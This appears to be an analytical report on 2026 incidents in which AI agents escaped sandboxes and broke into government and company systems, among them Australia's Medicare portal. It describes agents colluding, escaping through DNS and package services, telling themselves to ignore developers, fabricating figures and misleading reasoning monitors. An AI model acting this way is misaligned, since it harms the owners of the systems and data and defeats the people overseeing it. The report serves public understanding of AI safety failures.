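OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The fullest chronology, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government released to parliament in November. According to that chronology, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government health-statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a web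 portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It got in between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time. It was still 18 June in the United States, and most reports give that date.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later called the Australian breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated". They were accidental on the company's part, since nobody there had told the agent to break in. But "accidental" is a poor description of what the agent did, because it had already looked for restricted data in one place, failed, and gone on to another.

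OpenAI and the Australian government broadly agree that the agent obtained public statistics and non-public files, and neither has reported that it saw a patient's records. The portal deals in statistics aggregated across many patients. In its first notice to Services Australia, OpenAI said it had seen no sign that the model had opened individual patients' records, taken personal details or login credentials, deleted anything or given itself a way to return.

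Some press accounts were less precise. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, describe the portal as "containing private information", though they also report that the agents did not reach individuals' medical records. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* places the data on the Department of Health's website, but the released documents name Services Australia's portal.

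Accounts also varied on whether the agent had only read from the server or had also written to it. The Jakarta Post's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the agent "accessed" files, and OpenAI's public apology used the same verb. In a more specific email to Services Australia, the company said that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created "a small test file on the server", which it then read back. The file sounds harmless, but by OpenAI's own account the agent had made a slight change to a government computer, which "accessed" does not convey.

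### Fourteen weeks from break-in to announcement

Neither OpenAI nor Australia knew about the break-in for almost eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, Australian time (11 August in California), after reviewing what the company described as billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia.

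OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 in the morning on 10 September, using an address the agency keeps for security tip-offs from the public. The email was five paragraphs long and ended "Best", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian's reporting. It offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI later explained that it had held back until it could finish investigating and send the agencies a full report, and conceded that it ought to have passed on its early findings before then.

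The Australian government was largely responsible for the remaining two weeks of delay. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day, and its staff found the email on the afternoon of Friday, 11 September. They began testing the claim on Monday and confirmed the weakness on Tuesday, 15 September. That day they informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber and signals intelligence agency. The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after OpenAI had sent the email. Services Australia first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. By then, government staff were worried that the company might make the matter public before the government was ready.

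Altman could have raised the matter at a more senior level when he met Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, earlier in September. Marles has said that Altman did not mention it.

Albanese announced the breach to reporters in New York on 23 September (24 September in Australia). Altman briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI there the same day. Albanese called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, but said there had been no "broader compromises" of the country's network.

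The delay deserved the criticism, but the Australian government's handling of the report was also a problem. The email said that a foreign company's AI system had broken into a government server, but OpenAI sent it to a queue meant for members of the public reporting bugs. A company of its size could have found a more suitable contact. Still, after Services Australia read the email, the news took about a week to reach the prime minister's office.

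### What Australia has learned and done since

The reported number of Australian sites involved has grown. By early October, Bot Mutiny had counted four government systems that an OpenAI model reached in June. A week later, its *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) referred to OpenAI's notice of a sixth government site. An agent broke into the Medicare portal, but these counts do not show that one broke into each of the other sites. OpenAI admits more generally in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to".

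OpenAI published that apology on 28 September, the day before the White House signing. The company promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). The article called the June intrusion the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

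Kwon apologised in person to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Altman had declined to appear. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, monitor the training of new models more closely, and search its agents' test activity back to November 2025 for other breaches. He told the committee the company had learnt that it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

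He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches. A legal deadline would have mattered here, since without one the company withheld its findings for four weeks. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government websites, and that it would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". The Australian case has not tested that claim, which was plainly aimed at OpenAI.

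The government set up a task force to investigate the breaches and had its agencies carry out a rapid review. It also plans dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027, and Information Age says the affair has given the government "more fuel" for it. Ministers have reason to be cautious because they want American AI companies to invest in Australia. Voters were already wary of AI before they heard about the breaches. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44 per cent of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

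### The ChatGPT users' images

On the day it disclosed the SEC and Census cases, OpenAI also admitted that agents had exposed its users' images. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls this the first publicly known example of the company's agents mishandling user data. OpenAI had found 53 instances in which agents took images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, so a stranger would have needed the exact address to find a picture.

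The agents had the images because OpenAI trains its models on the conversations of ChatGPT users who have not opted out. It excludes data from business accounts unless an administrator opts in. Before training, the company removes account details and filters out names, contact details and account numbers. The agents sent some of this material out while using outside services for their work. OpenAI says this happened before it added new safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack.

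The number is small, but OpenAI has not answered the most important questions about the pictures. It would not say when the agents posted them. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that the company also declined to say whether they were AI-generated or identified real people. Three people who know how OpenAI works told Reuters that personal details can survive anonymisation, which seems plausible for photographs.

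OpenAI says it cannot link the images to the accounts they came from, a result of the privacy measures. That protects the users if the pictures show nothing revealing, but it also means the company cannot easily warn the people whose pictures it lost. By late September the hosting sites had removed most of the images, and OpenAI was still trying to have the rest taken down.

Business customers may face a related risk when they use agents. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told Mills it was "certainly plausible" that a company's agent with access to sensitive information could reveal some of it while carrying out an instruction. Nobody has reported such a case among the incidents OpenAI disclosed, and the 53 images came from its research environment.

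### Other websites that researchers named

The government cases emerged during a wider search that began with the German programmers' wiki. Within hours of the Reuters report on 4 September, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing other sites where similar agents had posted. He had given his own AI agent the published wiki data and told it to look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. He belongs to an online group, Swarmchasers, which told Axios it had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including one related to high-school chemistry.

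Fortune reported 12 further sites, which may overlap with the volunteers' list. Because these agents had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from anything, researchers thought they were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Cormac Slade Byrd of Nightingale, the group that first found the wiki activity, said the agents had tried to collude in many places and in many ways, both before and after the period covered by the group's original report.

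This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Australia. Shared names and phrases can link a post to a known group of agents, but they do not show what task the agents had or whether the agents did anything to a site beyond writing on it. Most of these cases are best described as "likely" until OpenAI confirms them.

### The cases compared

| Case | Date in 2026 | Agents' task | What they did or obtained | How it came to light | Source |
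|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Education Department | 17 June | Apparently a test question about school statistics | Failed hacking attempt; no non-public data | Transluce | Cable and colleagues |
| US Census Bureau | Summer | Research, by OpenAI's general description | Read Census data with publicly available developer keys | OpenAI's review, with details from Transluce | Constantin |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission | Summer | Research, by OpenAI's general description | Read public information and posted some of it elsewhere | OpenAI's review, with details from Transluce | NPR |
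| CDC, White House and other US federal and state sites | Not specified | Not established | Aggressive probing short of hacking; no non-public data; some not clearly OpenAI's | Transluce | Cable and colleagues |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Apparently a search for old divorce records | Apparently failed hacking attempts; not firmly attributed to OpenAI | Transluce | Cable and colleagues |
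| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June, before the Medicare breach | Research on medical spending | Failed attempt to get non-public medical data | Documents released to parliament | Information Age |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | Research on medical spending | Public and non-public data; wrote one small test file; no known patient records | OpenAI's review | Information Age |
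| ChatGPT users' images | Before OpenAI's post-July safeguards | Not disclosed | Posted 53 images to hosting sites | OpenAI's review | Mills |
| Other websites, at least 14 by one count | Not specified | Not established | Likely agent posts | Volunteer researchers | Axios |

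## How common was this behaviour, and how dangerous was it?

By late September, companies and researchers had publicly described a few dozen incidents. On 26 September, three days before the White House signing, Mills reported in Axios (*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside security researchers were investigating tens of thousands. Sources said the total could grow well beyond that.

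### What the tens of thousands are

In this count, an incident is any case in which a frontier model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic". Examples include escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, getting round a guardrail, setting up a message board, trying to avoid a monitor, and self-prompting, in which a model writes instructions for itself. Some incidents happened in the real world and others in internal tests, and failed attempts also count. Some of the testing resembled red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses, so the total includes some misbehaviour that the companies were looking for.

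The number comes from unnamed people. Mills does not break it down by company or separate tests from real-world cases, and the OpenAI spokesperson in the article talks about the pause in training rather than the count. It is also unclear what counts as one incident. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and agents made more than 15,000 edits to the German programmers' wiki. An investigator could count each event as one incident or as hundreds or thousands.

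According to Mills's sources, the incidents varied in severity, were comparable to what OpenAI had disclosed in the preceding days, and mostly were not known to have caused real-world harm. "How about the others?" asked Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of the AI industry, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (2026). The question is fair, since "not known" is a weak assurance while investigators are still reading logs. Nobody noticed the break-in at Australia's Medicare portal, for example, for almost eight weeks. But "toll" in his title suggests a count of victims, and the Axios figure is closer to a count of attempts, an unknown share of which failed or never left a test environment.

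### The 1.5 per cent figure

The only published rate in the Axios article comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model it released on 22 September. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's test results and known risks. Mills reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of certain test runs. Anthropic stressed that these were adversarial experiments in which the model could not solve the task without escaping.

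Mills uses the figure to explain how the total could be so large. Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so a small percentage can still add up. The expected number of incidents is simply the number of runs multiplied by the rate. For 10,000 incidents at 1.5 per cent, a company would need

10,000 ÷ 0.015 ≈ 667,000 runs,

and for 20,000, the least that "tens of thousands" can naturally mean, about 1.3 million. Those would all have to be runs of the impossible kind, which are presumably a small part of any company's testing. If a company made 300,000 such runs, it would expect 4,500 attempts.

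So the 1.5 per cent cannot account for the total by itself, nor should it, because it describes one behaviour of one model, while the Axios count covers many behaviours, several models and at least two companies. Mills's general point still holds, though, because the companies keep far more records than "hundreds of thousands" suggests. In a September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic described searching roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of agents working under other agents. Ten thousand incidents would be about one for every 48,000 of those transcripts.

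### Why test rates do not carry over to ordinary use

A model's overall rate of misbehaviour is an average over all the situations it meets, weighted by how often each occurs. An adversarial test measures the rate in one kind of situation, chosen because it makes misbehaviour likely. If, for illustration, one ordinary task in a thousand were impossible without leaving the sandbox, and the model never tried to leave during the rest, the 1.5 per cent rate would fall to 15 attempts per million tasks. That result depends almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is invented.

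However, a low rate in this test matters because agents do encounter impossible tasks. Users ask them to work with missing files and locked accounts, and unsolvable tasks dominated the discussion on the message board before the Hugging Face attack.

Similar models can also show very different rates under different tests. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic now runs on new Claude models before deploying them. The agent gets a routine job in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and something that would help it finish, such as a file or a set of credentials, is placed outside. The instructions may stress urgency or ask the agent to search for something, but they never tell or allow it to leave the sandbox. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the first, so nothing reaches the real world.

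Across more than 1,700 scenarios, the Claude 5.5 models and the newer Mythos 5.2 reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of cases, according to Yang (2026) in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Anthropic distinguishes this from misaligned use, in which the agent goes on to use what it found without any reasonable basis for thinking it was allowed. The same models engaged in misaligned use in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of cases, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5 and 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

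Anthropic also built a simulated hacking exercise, modelled on its own incidents, that could not be solved within the permitted area. The company found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two later models.

The closest figure to a rate for ordinary work comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use of Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. Anthropic caught occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions. All the attempts were aimed at finishing the user's task.

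That rate is at least 150 times lower than 1.5 per cent, but the two figures use different units. A completion usually means a single response from the model, and an agent may produce hundreds of them in one job. If an agent needed 200 completions per job and the attempts were spread evenly, a rate of 0.01 per cent would mean such an attempt in up to 2 per cent of its jobs. The true figure is probably lower, since attempts tend to cluster and 0.01 per cent is an upper limit. Still, the internal figure does not prove that misbehaviour is extremely rare in long tasks.

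The table shows how many runs it would take to produce 10,000 cases at each of these rates. It also includes AISI's hacking exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms the count for that exercise, nine runs out of 43.

| Setting | Model | Behaviour | Rate | Needed for 10,000 cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks impossible inside the sandbox | Opus 5.5 | Tried to escape | 1.5% | 667,000 runs | Mills |
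| Siren | Claude 5.5 models, Mythos 5.2 | Reached outside, or tried to | 21–32% | 31,000–48,000 runs | Yang |
| Siren | Claude 5.5 models, Mythos 5.2 | Misaligned use of what was outside | 0.6–1.6% | 625,000–1.7 million runs | Yang |
| Simulated exercise based on real incidents | Mythos 5 | Severely harmful action | About 80% | 12,500 runs | Anthropic |
| Simulated exercise based on real incidents | Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 | Severely harmful action | About 30% | 33,000 runs | Anthropic |
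| AISI hacking exercise | Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned action affecting real people or organisations | 21% | 48,000 runs | Anthropic |
| Internal use at Anthropic | Opus 5 | Tried to get round a restriction | Under 0.01% of completions | Over 100 million completions | Anthropic |

A laboratory could record a five-figure number of incidents in a few weeks of hard testing, or over a very long period of mostly well-behaved work. Nobody can turn the Axios total into a probability that a customer's agent will misbehave without knowing how many of the incidents came from each.

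### How many were serious

Anthropic's search of its transcripts is more direct evidence of how common the behaviour was than the Axios count. In July the company searched about 141,000 test runs and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

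The company then widened the search to the 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2 per cent, for Claude to review. Anthropic reported that the review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as bad or worse.

If that is right, Anthropic's share of the tens of thousands consists almost entirely of less serious events. But the search would have missed an agent that evaded a monitor without using the internet, and it left out tests that outsiders such as AISI ran on their own systems. The search also relied on a Claude model for the second round of reading. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the agent's repeated statements that everything was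 simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

The four known incidents also look worse than they did in July. Anthropic now says that Opus 4.7 deleted records at the company it attacked, as well as downloading user data in bulk. Mythos 5 needed a phone number for an email account, and to buy one it tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency.

### Was Hugging Face a one-off?

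Some people at OpenAI told Mills that later disclosures were likely to be less severe, because the company had improved its controls and because the attack came out of unusual testing with an unreleased model. Security researchers agreed that simple fixes would prevent some of what had made the episode look dangerous.

There is good evidence that simple fixes can help. In July, Anthropic judged that its models would probably not have gone onto the internet if the instructions had stated clearly which systems were part of the exercise. AISI has stopped giving agents internet access by default in its hacking tests.

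Siren provides firmer support, since O'Rahilly and Kaviani could run the same scenarios with and without a fix. The simplest fix was a paragraph of instructions that described the sandbox and its limits and told the agent to stop and report when it lacked permission. That alone cut the rate at which agents reached outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent, and to about 2 per cent or less for the newest models, according to Yang. The researchers also gave agents a tool for reporting holes in the sandbox, and tried an automatic check on each action before it ran. With all three measures, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and 0.1 per cent for Mythos 5.

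Other executives and safety researchers doubted that any company could prevent all such behaviour. They told Mills that the new models pursue a task with extraordinary persistence, and that whoever writes the restrictions has to foresee every way the models might go wrong. Models often get past guardrails using techniques that no human had thought of.

A sandbox blocks everything except what the developer allows, so nobody has to guess what the agent will try. But an agent that can reach nothing is of little use, so developers leave some route open. Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's agents got out through the software-package service, their only permitted connection. He thought the known events might be "just the tip of the iceberg". He pointed out that the escapes continued after the Hugging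 Face incident, and that in late September OpenAI caught an agent reaching a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that computers use to look up internet addresses. An engineer who blocks web traffic can easily leave DNS open, because so much else depends on it.

Anthropic's experience also supports the doubters. The company admitted in its September assessment that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. It now has such a test, but expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

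Anthropic also withdrew much of its July defence that the incidents were closer to operational failures because the models thought they were in a simulation. Researchers had re-run the models from chosen points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of harm but usually still attacked. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

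In July the company had taken some comfort from a research model that stopped on its own. That model kept attacking in most of the re-runs, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did better than its record suggests. It had assumed that the real company was a legitimate target, and it attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

These results make it hard to call the behaviour a "one-off". Models from several developers broke into outside systems, and Anthropic's first known case came months before the Hugging Face attack. The scale of that attack may still prove exceptional. Nothing else made public by late September matched hundreds of agents attacking one company together, and the agents in each of Anthropic's four incidents worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done.

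No list of forbidden tricks can be complete, but that objection applies only to lists. The instruction that worked so well in Siren gave a general rule for what to do at a boundary, and the newer models mostly followed it. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the company cautions that they are not probabilities for real use and that good instructions do not replace repairing the sandbox. It has not fully established why its newer models do better. The results also do not show how OpenAI's models would behave, especially with hundreds of them sharing a message board.

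### The risk of catastrophe

None of the known incidents came close to a catastrophe, though Anthropic said they had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such failures could be. In an August risk report, the company rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", and it kept that rating when it released Opus 5.5 in September.

The "low" rating is a judgement with no published probability behind it. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent writer who reviews these documents at length, tentatively agreed with it for Mythos 5.2 in November. But in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), he also wrote that the company gathers a lot of data and then decides how it feels about the result, so such ratings are "ultimately" a matter of "vibes".

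Outside checks could support these ratings, but they have been narrow. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and explicitly did not try to assess the model's alignment. Anthropic has agreed to a separate METR investigation of the four break-ins, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Its initial term is eight weeks, compared with the six days that outside investigators spent at OpenAI's offices.

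## What did OpenAI know, and when did it tell others?

Some people at OpenAI had reason to worry about its agents before the attack on Hugging Face. Two employees wrote to executives months before the attack. In late May an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, and on 27 June a security alarm went off. OpenAI disclosed what happened in May and June in its technical report after the attack. A newspaper made the employees' emails public.

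### The employees' emails

On 29 September, during Altman's keynote at OpenAI's developer conference, The New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) online. Its reporters had seen emails in which two employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The employees feared the company could not judge how advanced the models were or keep them secure. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures.

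The newspaper did not name the employees or the executives who replied, and it dated the exchange only to "months before" the agents went rogue. According to a long Chinese retelling of the article, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), staff said that Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, usually made such decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. That does not show that either Brockman or Stuckey wrote the reply.

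OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns and had slowed some of its development. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster. In the reply that 凤凰网 reported, he did not dispute the emails.

OpenAI had already conceded part of the employees' point in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. The paper says that OpenAI's earlier monitoring concentrated on models that staff were using internally and on the main reinforcement-learning runs. It did not cover every run in which a model used tools. The attack on Hugging Face came out of a cybersecurity test, the kind of work the employees had said was poorly monitored. But nothing in the published account suggests that the employees foresaw agents working together or attacking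 other companies.

The New York Times presented the emails as part of a pattern, but some of its other examples concern outsiders breaking into OpenAI, which is a different problem. In July, researchers at the security firm Hacktron used an Anthropic model to find a way into OpenAI that could have exposed staff Slack conversations. Stuckey belittled the lengths they had gone to, then apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, the Objective-See Foundation reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history to someone who had already compromised the user's device. The report sat in OpenAI's official programme until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company directly.

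Complaints of this second kind go back years. In November five people told Reuters that staff had taken security concerns to OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). They feared that foreign governments could easily get hold of the company's technology. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme "doing its job". These complaints are little evidence of whether anyone expected trouble from the agents themselves. But some of the staff who made them thought management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic, which is close to the reason the executives gave in the emails.

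### The alarm on 27 June

Better monitoring might not have been enough, because OpenAI's monitoring did detect suspicious activity in June. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes the company's technical report of 26 August. A security tool flagged the activity on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen one agent using the board and others accessing the internet without permission.

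OpenAI admits in its report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response." The admission is fair but mild, since the attack on Hugging Face began less than two weeks after the alarm and depended on the same two failures, a shared place to write and a route to the internet. The staff on call may have taken the notes for cheating on a test, which developers see often and rarely treat as an emergency. If so, the company had no rule for when cheating becomes a security incident, and someone under pressure to keep tests on schedule had to decide.

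### Who told the public first

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face incident the day after it understood what had happened. But outsiders were still adding details as late as 25 September, when independent researchers reported that the agents had tried to send messages to Anthropic's Claude and had used other AI models to defeat websites' anti-bot checks, according to 凤凰网.

OpenAI handled the German programmers' wiki incident worse. Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not made the incident public. It said it had to expand its practices for disclosing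 misalignment and promised a reporting framework within weeks, according to SiliconANGLE.

OpenAI said the two episodes belonged to different categories. It had followed ordinary security procedures for Hugging Face because another company had suffered a breach. It saw the wiki as more like a research finding, which it publishes when it thinks the finding is worth sharing. In July, for instance, OpenAI had described a model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox to post code to GitHub, a public site for sharing software. The Next Web accepts that the distinction is real, but the distinction fits the wiki poorly because a volunteer outside the company had been deleting the agents' pages in June.

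The promised framework came on 16 September. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety staff assign it to one of three tracks. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has six business days to publish a case that is ready, twelve if it needs a minor investigation, and longer if it is complex. Employees who are overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership. Cases that involve third parties will generally go on the longest track. This is reasonable, because publishing a weakness before its owner has fixed it invites attacks, but it means the public will generally wait longest to learn about cases that affected somebody outside OpenAI. The framework allows an early notice while an investigation continues, which would reduce this problem if OpenAI used it often.

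With the framework, OpenAI disclosed six incidents that no outsider had exposed. In one, an unreleased model of the Astra family, OpenAI's next generation, wrote instructions to itself in its working summaries to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched GitHub for access keys that other people had exposed, tried to use disposable email accounts, and then invented the company earnings figures it could not find. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the six as behaviour "observed in the last six months", although the earliest dates from October 2025. The description and the date are consistent if OpenAI noticed the older cases late.

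In the last week of September, Albanese announced the Medicare break-in, and Transluce announced the attempt on the Education Department's website. That same week, OpenAI disclosed the Census and SEC cases and the leaked images. It also admitted that an internal model had published a researcher's GitHub access token while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Mills reported that Altman was referring to OpenAI's continuing review when he admitted the company had been slower than it wanted.

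Before 16 September, OpenAI mostly confirmed what a victim or a reporter had already made public. It volunteered several embarrassing cases after that date, though outsiders still first reported the two most serious intrusions on government sites.

### What the rules required

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that there was "no industry wide framework with explicit disclosure standards". That was narrowly true, but OpenAI had already accepted two kinds of reporting duties.

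The first came from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI had signed. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter has applied since August 2025, The Next Web points out. Once developers become aware of an incident, the chapter gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen days to report some other serious harms.

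The second came from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which covers critical safety incidents. To meet both sets of rules, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026, which has a section on incidents and external reporting. The framework defines systemic risk by events that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property at once.

A threshold that high excludes nearly everything the agents did that summer. The Hugging Face incident is the most likely to fall under the European five-day rule, and OpenAI's announcement would have met that deadline if the five days began when the company recognised the agents as its own. OpenAI took a month to notify Australia, which would have exceeded either European limit if the code had covered that case. No rule of either kind clearly required a developer to tell the public that its agents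 had filled a hobbyist's wiki with exam answers.

Chen had a point about minor misbehaviour, which the September framework was meant to cover. But OpenAI excused itself too much when it said more broadly that neither it nor the AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. It had written an incident procedure four months earlier, but had not extended it to small events that showed its controls were failing.

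### The pause announced on 18 August

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice before the White House meeting. It attributed the first stoppage to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the company's main document on severe risks. OpenAI reached that judgement on 7 August and confirmed it on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, which explains that a Critical model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was not involved in the attack, according to Le360's *OpenAI tightens AI safety controls after agents escape security test* (2026).

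The two-week pause was limited to reinforcement learning on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Straight after the attack, OpenAI had separately halted any research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It allowed such runs again fairly quickly, with restrictions. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, as did many other jobs involving Astra. OpenAI's announcement describes the two-week pause in the past tense, so the public seems to have learned of it when it was over or nearly over.

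OpenAI strengthened the barriers around programs that run model-written code, so that one compromised service would no longer open a path to the internet, and built a new monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small piece of text the model produces) and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. Staff must pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI requires this for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

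The investigation is weaker because it relied on the models' written reasoning. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points to research, some of it from Anthropic, in which such reasoning did not always reflect models' real motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make such concealment less likely.

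OpenAI resumed before it had finished all this. Its post says it had "defined and started implementing" the stronger security requirements and was still moving work into the new environments. It was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The pause from 20 September to 1 October

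The new controls failed within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent was training on a search task that used a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. It reached a public chatbot through a gap in the DNS filtering.

The alarm exceeded the August target. TechSpot reports that it sounded within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The August procedure gave staff half an hour to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work, so the human response was slow too. This resembles 27 June, when staff had also been alerted. A later review found earlier cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed at the time, according to 凤凰网.

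This pause was much broader. It covered training, testing and any use of tools by OpenAI's most capable models. The company's incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), states the reason with some candour: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". (A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that an activity is safe enough to carry on.)

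OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October. According to its incident report, the company stopped the affected run first and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest, so the full stoppage may have been shorter than eleven days. The public learned of the pause on Saturday 26 September, within the six-business-day limit OpenAI had set itself ten days earlier.

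OpenAI promised to resume only after confirming that the gap was closed and red-teaming the system further. It abandoned that training run and planned a new one with better alignment. On 28 September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its researchers' concerns. The same day it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it, though it calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star". Training resumed three days later.

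Outsiders learned most of the details of the new safeguards after that:

- On 23 October OpenAI said that it was cutting frontier models off from the internet altogether during training, as Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reported. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that the company used its strongest models to look for ways out.
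- On 9 November it introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads.
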